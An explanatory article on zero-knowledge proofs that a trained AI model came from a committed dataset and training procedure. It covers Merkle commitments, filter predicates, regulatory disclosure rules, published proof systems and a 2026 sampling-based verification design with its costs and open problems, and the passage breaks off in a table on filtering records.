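# Proving Which Data and Training Procedure Produced an AI Model: Filters, Regime Claims and Zero-Knowledge Proofs

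## What is a training proof, and which claims is it meant to support?

A zero-knowledge training proof is a cryptographic method that lets the organisation that trained an AI model (the trainer) convince a regulator, auditor or treaty partner (the verifier) that the model came from a particular dataset and training procedure, without revealing either. Researchers have built such proofs for small models and for single fine-tuning steps of larger ones, but proofs for the full training of the largest models exist only as designs.

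A developer might say "we removed hazardous biology texts before training" to reassure a government that its model will not help anyone build a pathogen. An outsider has little evidence to check this claim against. The developer keeps the training data on its own servers and usually treats it as a trade secret. Any filtering happened months before the release. The finished model is of limited help because it consists of billions of numbers, with no list of the documents used to train it. If the model fails to answer a question about toxins, its training data may have contained nothing about them, or the developer may have trained it afterwards to refuse.

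That leaves the developer's own documents. In *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) point out that model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models, are self-declared, and that audits based on the developer's documentation invite selective reporting. Direct inspection works better where the data is open. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) note that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first widely used image generators, and that the public knows this only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. A developer could also hand over everything and let the verifier repeat the filtering and training, but this would take as much computation as the original run and reveal the developer's secrets.

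The biology statement also contains two claims, that the developer filtered the data and that this model was trained on the filtered data. The second is easy to overlook, but a developer could carefully filter a dataset, show the filtered copy to an auditor, and train on the original.

### Training steps, commitments and Merkle roots

A language model is, physically, a long list of numbers called weights. Training begins from starting weights, usually random ones, and changes them in small steps. In each step the trainer's machines take a batch of documents, have the model predict each next piece of text from what precedes it, and sum up the errors in a single number, the loss. They then work backwards through the model to calculate, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This set of values is the gradient. An update rule, the optimiser, shifts the weights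 so as to lower the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. Practical optimisers also carry some memory from one step to the next.

As a running example, suppose a developer trains a model on one billion documents in 100,000 steps. If the run uses each document once, every step reads 10,000 of them. Suppose also that the developer fixes the architecture, optimiser, data order, random seeds and numerical precision in advance, in a training specification. Each step is then a calculation with one correct answer. (On real graphics processors this takes extra work, because the order in which the chip adds numbers can vary between repetitions, which can change the rounding.) The run is a sequence of 100,000 such calculations, each starting from the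 weights the previous one produced. A verifier who could check every calculation, and that the weights passed unchanged from each one to the next, would have checked the run.

Before checking claims about hidden data, a verifier needs assurance that the data will stay the same throughout the check. A commitment, a short published value that fixes the data, provides this. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a commitment as hiding if it reveals nothing about the data, and binding if nobody can later open it to different data. A commitment is usually built with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 256-bit string. It is binding because nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. To make it hiding, the trainer attaches a secret random string to each document before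 hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could hash a text they suspect is in the dataset and check for a match.

The trainer could hash the whole dataset as one file, but then it would have to produce the whole file in order to open the commitment. A Merkle root avoids this by hashing in pairs. With four documents D1 to D4 and a hash function H, the trainer computes

- h1 = H(D1), h2 = H(D2), h3 = H(D3), h4 = H(D4)
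- h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4)
- R = H(h12, h34)

and publishes only the root R. To show later that D3 is the third document, the trainer hands over D3 together with h4 and h12. The verifier hashes D3, combines the result with h4, combines that with h12, and compares the outcome with R. Had the trainer altered a single comma in D3, the final value would differ. The verifier learns nothing about the other three documents.

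The gain grows with the size of the list. One billion documents need a tree of 30 levels, since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, so opening any one document takes 30 helper values of 32 bytes each, less than a kilobyte in all. An opening shows that a document is in the list, but a plain Merkle root provides no efficient way to show that a document is absent from it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening D3 reveals it to the verifier. A trainer who wants to keep even that document private needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of a benefit for citizens who earn less than $30,000. The threshold is public, the income is secret, and the citizen proves that the income is below the threshold without revealing the amount. For training data, the root R and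 a filter might be public, while a document, its random string and its path up the tree would be secret. The trainer would prove that the document belongs under R and passes the filter.

Such a proof must have three properties, as formulated by Balan and colleagues. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals only that the statement is true. In practice, soundness can fail with a tiny probability, called the soundness error, and in many systems it holds only against dishonest provers with limited computing power.

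A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a calculation without seeing its secret inputs. In the common approach, as Scaramuzza and colleagues describe it, the prover rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime, encodes all the intermediate values in a polynomial, and commits to that polynomial. If the calculation was done correctly, a particular equation between polynomials holds, and the verifier tests that equation at a few random points. The test works because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is one billion and the verifier picks from 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false equation passes one test with a probability below 10⁻²⁹. The prover mixes in random values so that what the verifier sees at the tested points reveals nothing about the secret inputs.

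A Merkle root is 256 bits long, so in principle a vast number of different datasets share the same root. Whatever the developer trained on, some harmless dataset with the root R almost certainly exists. Proving only that such a dataset exists would therefore be worthless, so the developer has to prove that it knows one. Cryptographers call this a proof of knowledge. It works because nobody can find a second dataset that fits a root that is already public.

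A prover usually does far more work to produce a proof than a verifier does to check it. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, use "verifiable training" to mean proofs that a model's new weights result from running the declared procedure on the committed data with the agreed architecture and settings. They reviewed 27 studies on machine learning with zero-knowledge proofs, published between 2017 and August 2025. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research concerns inference (the use of a finished model) and that data preparation and training remain underexplored. Balan and colleagues knew of no system that covered the whole path from raw data to a model's output. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design for the largest training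 runs, though most of its figures are estimates.

### From a sentence to a predicate

A proof establishes a formal relation between committed objects, and nothing beyond that relation. The word "hazardous" has no meaning in a series of additions and multiplications. Somebody must first turn the sentence into a predicate, that is, a calculation that takes the committed data and returns true or false. For the biology claim it might run as follows. The trainer knows one billion documents such that

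1. the documents hash to the published root R;
2. F returns 0 for each of them, where F is a fixed filter that returns 1 for any text it classes as hazardous biology;
3. the committed training specification, run on these documents from the committed starting weights, yields the final weights to which the trainer has also committed.

The third condition rules out the method that the careful but dishonest developer used above. It also takes by far the most computation to prove, because the proof must cover all 100,000 steps, whereas the filter runs only once on each document.

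The second condition replaces "hazardous" with F's output. Suppose F only checks for a list of English keywords, and the dataset contains a hazardous laboratory protocol in Finnish. F returns 0 for the protocol, the predicate is true, and the proof is valid. Soundness still holds because the proven statement is about F's output. Cryptography cannot show whether F is a good filter, which requires biologists' judgment and tests on sample texts.

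The three conditions also omit the claim that anything was removed, so a dataset of cookery books would satisfy them even if nobody had filtered it. For most purposes this does no harm, since the verifier cares about what the model read. A verifier who wants evidence of the removal itself needs a second root, over the unfiltered documents, and a further condition that links the two lists.

Some statements cannot be expressed as a computation on committed files. "We obtained the data lawfully" depends on contracts, statutes and events that no committed file contains. The nearest computable substitute might be "each document carries a valid digital signature from a publisher on this list", but the difference between the two claims could matter legally.

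### The kinds of claim

Content claims concern what the training data contains. One example is the biology claim, and another is the weaker claim that F flags no more than a certain share of the documents. A verifier can test the weaker claim by sampling. If a share q of the documents breaks the rule, the chance that k random draws all miss them is (1 − q)^k. If one per cent of the billion documents break it, the chance that 4,605 draws miss all ten million is about 10^−20. If only one document breaks it, the same number of draws will include it about once in 217,000 attempts. A claim of complete absence therefore needs a check of every document, or some cleverer construction.

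Provenance claims concern where data came from or under what licence the trainer obtained it. Digital signatures provide the evidence for these claims. Balan and colleagues describe C2PA, an industry standard under which a camera or an editing program signs a record of a file's origin. A predicate can test whether a signature is valid, but not whether the signer told the truth. Claims that exclude a particular source ("nothing from this newspaper's archive") are also provenance claims, but they require proving absence from a list, which is harder.

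Regime claims concern how the model was trained: the number of steps, the optimiser, or the absence of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its outputs instead of having it imitate text. They include claims about compute, which regulators measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions or multiplications that a training chip performs. The developer in the running example stays at or below 10^25 FLOP if its 100,000 steps average no more than 10^20 each. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat compute as a separate category from procedure and data content. They would enforce compute claims first, by having the trainer publish a limit before the run starts and prove during the run that the total stays below it.

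Proofs about a declared training run cannot rule out undeclared training. Suppose the developer completes its 100,000 steps, proves everything about them, and then trains a copy of the model for 500 more steps on the biology texts it had removed. Every proof about the declared run remains valid. A verifier with access to the weights in actual use could see that they differ from the committed final weights, but the weights in use normally sit on the trainer's machines, and nothing obliges the trainer to mention the copy. No predicate over the record of a run can show that the record is complete, because the committed objects don't include whatever the trainer left out. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as devices that watch the traffic between machines in a training cluster, or hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the work it has done.

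### Who wants such claims, and how anyone checks them now

Legislators have begun to require statements of these kinds, although neither the European nor the Californian rules call for a cryptographic proof. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The threshold remains in the version of *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, consolidated on 27 July 2026, which includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A developer who reports a total below 10^25 FLOP is making a regime claim, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that enforcement of the threshold relies on self-reporting.

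Article 53 of the same Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a "common minimal baseline" for the information in it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had powers to enforce these providers' duties, including powers to request documents, evaluate models and impose fines, so a company that publishes a false summary now runs a real risk. But an official who obtains a dataset from a provider still cannot confirm mathematically that the model came from that dataset.

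California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets that covers twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification". The developer who filtered out biology texts would report it under that last topic, probably in a sentence. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, so an illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings would find at most a lead to investigate. AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, it is enforced through the state's Unfair Competition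 Law, at the attorney general's discretion.

The AI company xAI is challenging the law in court, partly because it says disclosure would expose trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries give the public information it needs to choose between models. Mondaq reports that he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's pleadings too general. The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November 2026, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November. This dispute is over a summary of a few pages, and a demand for the datasets themselves would meet much stiffer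 resistance. Balan and colleagues give this conflict between openness and confidentiality as the motive for cryptographic audits.

The same conflict is sharper between states. A domestic regulator can compel a company to open its files, but a foreign government cannot, and it would hardly accept its rival's paperwork as evidence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem. Researchers have nevertheless drafted agreements that would depend on some kind of verification, including one by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) to prevent the "premature creation of artificial superintelligence".

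Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification methods must exist before negotiations begin. They cite nuclear safeguards and the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention as models, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 with no verification regime, as a warning. In some of their own examples, however, states signed agreements with the verification they had and improved it later. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances dates from 1987 and gained its Non-Compliance Procedure only in 1992, and nuclear inspectors gained environmental sampling only with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A training proof that covered only some of the claims above might therefore still be useful to negotiators.

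## How does a proof tie a model's weights to a committed dataset?

To rule out that a developer filtered one dataset and trained on another, a verifier needs a proof that links the committed dataset's Merkle root to the final weights through every training step.

Take step 40,000 of the running example, in which a developer trains on one billion documents in 100,000 steps of 10,000 documents each.

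The dataset root and a shuffling seed together determine which documents are in each batch. The seed is a number in the training specification that a fixed algorithm uses to generate the order of the documents. The same seed always gives the same order, so it determines which 10,000 positions the trainer must read at step 40,000. The trainer then proves, with one Merkle path per document, that its batch consists of the documents at those positions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version, in which the verifier knows the seed and recomputes the positions, and a private version, in which a zero-knowledge proof also hides the positions. In both versions, the trainer must commit to the seed in advance. If it could choose the order during training, it could read some documents fifty times and others never, and every document it read would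 still belong under the committed root.

The batch and the old weights determine the gradient. The trainer proves that it ran the model on the batch's documents, calculated the loss, and computed the gradient by backpropagation according to the specification.

The gradient and the optimiser fix the new weights. A common optimiser for language models, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

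- m(t+1) = β₁ · m(t) + (1 − β₁) · g(t)
- v(t+1) = β₂ · v(t) + (1 − β₂) · g(t)²
- w(t+1) = w(t) − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − η · λ · w(t)

Here m̂ and v̂ are the two averages after a correction for the early steps, and β₁, β₂, ε, η and λ are constants or schedules in the specification. The trainer has to commit to m and v along with the weights. Otherwise it could invent a value of m that moves the weights wherever it liked, even if it computed the gradient correctly.

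The developer publishes a commitment to the new weights, and step 40,001 must start from those weights. If any check in this chain is missing, the proof no longer ties the model to the data. Without the check on the batch, the developer can train on the unfiltered documents. Without the check on the gradient, it can present the right batch but use a gradient computed from other documents. Without the check on the update, it can add to the weights the difference between the declared model and one it trained elsewhere.

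Every claim about training data depends on this chain, because a filter result or a publisher's signature applies to the documents under the root, and only the chain links those documents to the model. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023), which formally defines this kind of proof, points out that a verifier can examine the committed dataset in further proofs. A trainer could therefore prove the chain once and attach several data claims to the same root. The chain begins at the starting weights, so it does not cover any data that shaped them.

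### Proofs that cover every step

The most direct method is to prove the full calculation of every training step. Garg and colleagues did this for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature, using 262,144 records of 1,024 features each (about 4 GB). Training took about one second, and producing the proof took over an hour. Most of that time went to checks that depend only on the data, so the trainer could reuse them for another model trained on the same data. The proof was under 350 MB.

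Neural networks are harder because they contain operations that are neither additions nor multiplications. One of the simplest is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the trainer supply two helper values for each input z, namely its absolute value z′ and a bit s that is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Then

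- the input is z = z′ · (2s − 1)
- the output is a = z′ · s
- on the way back, the gradient at the input is the gradient at the output times s

These are ordinary multiplications, which a proof can handle, as long as the trainer also proves that s is 0 or 1 and that z′ is not negative. Once the trainer has committed to the helper values, the proof no longer has to follow the order of training, so zkDL groups the same operation from many layers and steps and proves them together.

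A long training run also leaves the verifier with many proofs to check. Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), addresses this with incrementally verifiable computation. The proof for each step also establishes that the previous step's proof was valid, so the verifier checks a single proof at the end. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives Kaizen's proving time for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with eleven layers of weights.

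The systems that handle language models with billions of weights avoid most of the work by training only an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the trainer freezes a weight matrix W, learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *VeriLoRA* (2025), by Guofu Liao and colleagues, covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of such an adapter. Akgül and colleagues also prove adapter updates and fold the proofs of individual steps into one proof of 4 to 6 MB, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds.

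In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected the published performance figures for both adapter systems. They warn that such figures are not directly comparable because hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. Wang also co-wrote VeriLoRA.

| System | Model in the experiment | What the training changes | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | All weights | 518 s for the run, plus 3,690 s for the data checks |
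| Sun and colleagues (zkDL) | 8-layer network, 10 million weights | All weights | Under 1 s per step |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen) | VGG-11 | All weights | About 15 minutes per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | Adapter only | 122 to 249 s per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model, size not reported | Adapter only | 16.8 to 31.2 s per step |

A VeriLoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long to prove as to run. At 249 seconds each, 100,000 steps would occupy one graphics processor (GPU) for 288 days. Memory is also a limit. Xia and colleagues found that the prover allocates about 2.9 TB in total for a single step of a 7-billion-weight model, and that it fits on an 80 GB GPU only because it works through the layers one at a time. For the 13-billion-weight model with inputs of 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), the proof took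 327 seconds on an 80 GB GPU and would not have fitted on a 40 GB one. The faster times of Akgül and colleagues deserve more caution, because Xia and colleagues did not measure that system themselves and could find no model size for it.

An adapter proof also covers less of the training, because it starts from a frozen base model. If the developer in the running example fine-tuned its model on 20,000 filtered documents and proved every step, a verifier would know that those documents passed the filter, but the proof would not cover the billion documents the base model was trained on.

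Researchers have also looked for proofs that skip the training steps. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the trainer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then picks some texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-weight model, however long the training lasted. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but the proven statement does not mention the training data, so it cannot support the biology claim. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that the weights are close to an optimum. For a simple model whose loss on a given dataset has a single lowest point, this is good evidence about the data. But the loss of a large neural network has no such unique point, and training usually stops well before reaching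 any lowest point.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and what GPUs compute

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, while a model's weights are fractions. Provers usually handle this with fixed-point arithmetic, multiplying every number by a fixed scale and rounding the result. With a scale of 1,000, the number 0.123 becomes 123 and 0.456 becomes 456. Their product, 56,088, has been scaled twice, so the prover divides it by 1,000 and drops the remainder to get 56, which represents 0.056. Because this division is neither an addition nor a multiplication, the proof must separately show, after almost every multiplication, that the dropped remainder was between 0 and 999. Garg and colleagues say this truncation is a major reason that proving training takes so much computation.

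GPUs use floating point instead. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction with a limited number of digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Large-scale training commonly stores weights in a 16-bit format, BF16, and adds up products in a 32-bit format, FP32, which keeps 24 binary digits. The chip rounds after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result, which doesn't happen in arithmetic modulo a prime. In FP32, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the exact result needs a 25th digit. Adding another 1 gives the same number. But if the chip first adds 1 + 1 and then adds that 2 to 16,777,216, it gets 16,777,218.

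A fixed-point proof of a training step therefore proves a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. The results diverge in the first step, and every later step starts from weights that already differ. After 100,000 steps, the proven calculation would produce a model that nobody has trained or deployed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this gap acceptable for inference but not for training, where the proof is meant to show that the GPU performed a particular sequence of operations.

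The trainer could avoid the mismatch by training in the proof's own arithmetic, but this is slow. Garg and colleagues found that a one-second training run took 11.5 seconds in their protocol's 128-bit arithmetic, before any proving. The proof could instead allow small errors. Akgül and colleagues have it accept each new weight that falls within a set interval, and they report that the resulting models' perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rises by 2 to 3 per cent. However, a dishonest trainer could pick any value inside the interval for every adapter weight at every step.

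Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, C = A · B. In exact arithmetic, a verifier can check a product by picking a random vector r and comparing A · (B · r) with C · r. This test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, needs only a few matrix-vector multiplications, and modulo a prime p it misses an error in C with probability at most 1/p, even if only one entry is wrong. In floating point, the two sides add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they can disagree even when the GPU worked correctly. A proof about real GPU arithmetic therefore needs another way to check matrix products, and the method currently available is to recompute a sample of their entries.

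### The design of June 2026

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combines sampling with a strict order of events. Before training starts, the trainer publishes

h = H( H(specification), Root(dataset), Root(w(0)) )

The specification stays secret. It contains the architecture, optimiser, batch size, shuffling seed, precision and the order in which the hardware adds numbers, since this order changes the result. Meanwhile, the verifier draws a random number, the audit seed, and publishes a commitment to it. To make sure the specification describes something the trainer's machines actually run, the verifier also picks some random documents from the committed dataset, and the trainer performs and proves one training step on them.

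At every training step, the GPUs hash intermediate results from each layer of the model as they arise. The trainer computes Merkle roots of six tensors (arrays of numbers) per layer: the layer's input and output, the output of its attention mechanism, and the three arrays that feed attention. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and 126 layers, the GPUs hash about 35 GB per step. The trainer publishes the roots in the run record, where each entry includes a hash of the previous one. Independent devices on the cluster's network supply a second record, so the trainer cannot invent a consistent but fictional run.

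When training ends, the verifier signs the last entry of the run record, which freezes the record. The verifier then reveals the audit seed, from which both sides derive the steps, layers and entries to check. If the trainer knew the seed earlier, it could cheat everywhere the verifier would not check. Because the verifier has already committed to the seed, it cannot switch to a different one after seeing the record.

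For each selected step the trainer loads the stored weights and runs the step again on its GPUs. The repetition must match the original to the last bit, or the tensors will not fit the published roots. The trainer passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that executes a program and produces a proof that it did so correctly. The program inside is public, and it never repeats the training step as a whole. For one selected entry of a matrix product, it

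1. takes the row and the column that produce the entry, and checks their Merkle paths against the published roots;
2. recomputes the entry one multiplication and one addition at a time, rounding as the GPU does;
3. checks that the result is the value under the published root of the output.

The proof system still does its arithmetic modulo a prime. It splits each floating-point number into sign, exponent and fraction, and checks that these whole numbers follow the floating-point standard. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a multiplication and its addition together take about 90 constraints, the elementary equations of a proof. Functions such as ReLU are simpler, because a table can list the output for each of the 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs.

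One typical multiplication in the 405-billion-weight model yields 2,048 by 16,384 entries, about 33.6 million, each of them a sum of 16,384 products. Checking all of them would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, while checking 4,605 of them takes about 7 × 10⁹. To link the separate checks, the proof requires that each layer's output have the same root as the next layer's input, and that the root of the new weights follow from the old weights and the gradient under the declared optimiser.

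### What the samples catch

The formula for sampling documents also applies to the entries of a tensor. If a share f of them is wrong, k random checks all miss the fault with probability

P(miss) = (1 − f)^k

The verifier needs at least k = ln(1/τ) / −ln(1 − f) checks to push the miss probability below a target τ. For small f, this is close to ln(1/τ) / f. With τ = 10⁻²⁰ and f = 1%, ln(1/τ) is 46.05 and the approximation gives k = 4,605. The exact miss probability is then 0.99^4605, or about 8 × 10⁻²¹. The calculation holds only because the trainer published the root before anyone knew which entries the audit seed would select.

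The protection weakens quickly for smaller faults. The same 4,605 checks miss a fault in 0.1 per cent of the entries about 1 per cent of the time, and a fault in 0.01 per cent of them about 63 per cent of the time. Checking later layers may not expose the fault, because the trainer can calculate those layers correctly from the altered values, so they pass every check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their security against faults in less than one per cent of the entries as "a defense-in-depth argument, not a hard theorem".

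The same formula applies to the choice of steps. If the trainer has corrupted one per cent of the 100,000 steps and the verifier checks 1,000 of them, the probability that every check misses is 0.99^1000, or about 4.3 in 100,000. This assumes that checking a corrupted step always reveals the fault, which is likely but not certain when the verifier samples layers and entries. If the trainer has corrupted only one step, the verifier will fail to pick it 99 times out of 100.

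This is a serious limit for a claim that no hazardous text was in the training data. Each training step uses 10,000 documents, so the developer could slip 100,000 laboratory protocols back in over ten steps, and 1,000 checks would catch this only about one time in ten. The proof does not show whether ten steps out of 100,000 would teach the model much. The paper describes the scheme as "detection-grade".

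Large-scale substitution is much easier to detect, and the check takes little computation. The verifier opens part of the first layer's input at a random step and compares it with the committed documents for that step. If the trainer has secretly used α times as much data as it declared, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the steps contains undeclared material, and Q such checks catch it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks catch a doubling of the data with 99 per cent probability, and 49 catch a 10 per cent increase with the same probability.

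A verifier who cared mainly about data could make this comparison at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one committed tensor costs at most about $12, so 100,000 comparisons would cost up to about $1.2 million. Even then, a trainer could publish the right batch but use a gradient from another one. Only the deeper checks could reveal this substitution, and they cost too much to run on more than a sample of steps.

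To repeat a training step, the trainer needs the weights it had at that step, and one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes about 810 GB. The cost estimate allows for storing the weights from the last 100 steps, or 81 TB. Storing them for all 100,000 steps would take a thousand times as much. If any step of the run may be audited, the trainer must therefore be able to recreate each one exactly from saved checkpoints, or the verifier must audit the run in sections as it proceeds, with a fresh audit seed for each. If the trainer cannot open a selected entry, the verifier rejects the run, even if the trainer is honest. The verifier does not draw another entry, because a trainer could then avoid detection by claiming to have lost incriminating ones.

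Hardware faults cause the other difficulty. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect on the order of 100 to 1,000 such flips in a run of this size. If a flip altered a tensor, repeating the computation produces a slightly different tensor with a different root, so an honest trainer can no longer open the original commitment. But if the verifier forgives such failures, a dishonest trainer can blame hardware faults for its own. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing faults from cheating as an unsolved problem.

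### Measured and estimated costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the trainer's total overhead at about 2 to 10 per cent of the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. They contrast this with an earlier estimate by Mauricio Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

The largest component is based on a measurement, though one made at a much smaller scale. To make a run repeatable to the last bit, the trainer has to force the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows them down. The measurement compared normal and repeatable training of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. A repeatable step took 1.6 per cent longer with inputs of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent longer with 4,096 and 8.2 per cent longer with 8,192. The slowdown grows with input length because most of it arises in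 the backward pass through the attention mechanism.

They then applied this range to a model 58 times as large. Trainers of such models usually split single matrix multiplications across several GPUs, which the test did not do. The GPUs must then communicate, and in separate measurements, the settings that make this communication repeatable reduced bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent. The researchers estimate that the better setting could make each step take 6 to 10 per cent longer, although they expect that in practice the GPUs can do other work during much of this delay. They propose a custom program to remove the delay but have not yet built it.

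Nearly everything else is an estimate. For hashing during training they assume an overhead of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, with a faster program than the one behind their figure of 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. This covers the six tensors per layer, although the chain from one step to the next also requires roots for the gradients and the new weights. The cost of proving follows from three assumed numbers:

- one full step of the 405-billion-weight model takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints;
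- one GPU proves about one million constraints per second;
- 1,024 GPUs together prove about one billion per second.

The division gives 26,000 seconds, or about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs for one full step. At $2 per GPU-hour, this costs about $14,000. Each multiplication could plausibly require anywhere from 50 to 150 constraints, and the authors concede that the assumed proving speed may be optimistic. They also based the calculation on a group of 2,048 tokens. A step that reads 10,000 documents adds up the gradients of many such groups, so checking the full sum could cost considerably more.

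The low total also depends on how many steps the verifier checks. The 2 to 10 per cent estimate includes about $326,000 for audits, which covers ten full steps and 10,600 smaller checks of single tensors, layers and short runs of layers. The miss probability of 4.3 in 100,000, however, assumes 1,000 checked steps. Proving that many full steps, at $14,000 each, would cost about $14 million and more than double the upper end of the estimated overhead. Ten full steps alone would miss corruption in one per cent of steps about nine times in ten. The smaller checks improve on this, but each helps only if it covers a faulty tensor. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost about $1.4 billion, fourteen times as much as the training itself.

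### The missing proof of backpropagation

The backward pass is the most uncertain part of the design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in native floating point. zkDL and Kaizen prove backpropagation for image networks, in zkDL's case with ten million weights, but both use proof-friendly arithmetic. The June 2026 design relies on the same few operations in both directions, so its designers expect the backward pass to work like the forward one. Nobody has yet run both passes together at scale inside a virtual machine of this kind.

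Their first target is a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with only one million weights, whose proven gradients match the GPU's to the last bit. They call this the riskiest milestone of the project and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. It is one of thirteen open problems they list. If work on all of them goes well, they expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, but only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They have so far only outlined an extension to sparse models, which activate a small share of their weights at a time and include many of today's leading models.

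Later work has not filled the gap. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues judged that proving every backward pass of a large language model in the straightforward way was impractical with current techniques, so they turned to proofs about finished models. In a survey that November, Xia and colleagues ran six publicly available provers, including VeriLoRA, and all six required the model to be converted to whole numbers or fixed-point values before the proof began. They list finding number formats that suit both GPUs and proofs as an open problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that training in 8-bit whole numbers would remove the rounding problem and make Freivalds' quick test usable again, but they know of no leading model trained that way from start to finish.

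## How can a trainer prove that a data filter was applied?

A developer that says it applied a biology filter may mean that every document in the training data passes the filter, or that the training data is exactly what remained after filtering a larger collection. The two claims need different commitments.

Suppose the developer in the running example collected 1.2 billion documents, removed the 200 million that its filter F flagged, and trained on the remaining one billion. To prove the content claim that all of these pass F, the developer needs only the root of the training data and a fixed description of F. The proof doesn't involve the removed documents, so a developer that had also deleted every article critical of its own products could give the same proof.

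To prove that F alone removed those 200 million documents, the developer also needs a root over the raw corpus of 1.2 billion. The proof must also cover running F on the discarded documents, so the developer has to keep them. This removal claim implies the content claim, because if F removed everything it flags, whatever remains passes F. The content claim is enough for a government worried about pathogens, but a researcher who suspects that the developer dropped one political party's newspapers needs the removal claim.

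### Linking the training data to a raw corpus

A running count turns the removal claim into a predicate. The trainer goes through the raw corpus in order and records, for each document, F's verdict and the number of documents kept so far. With five documents, of which F flags two, the record looks like this:

| Raw document | F's verdict | Kept so far | Place in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
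| D1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D2 | 1 | 1 | removed |
| D3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D5 | 1 | 3 | removed |

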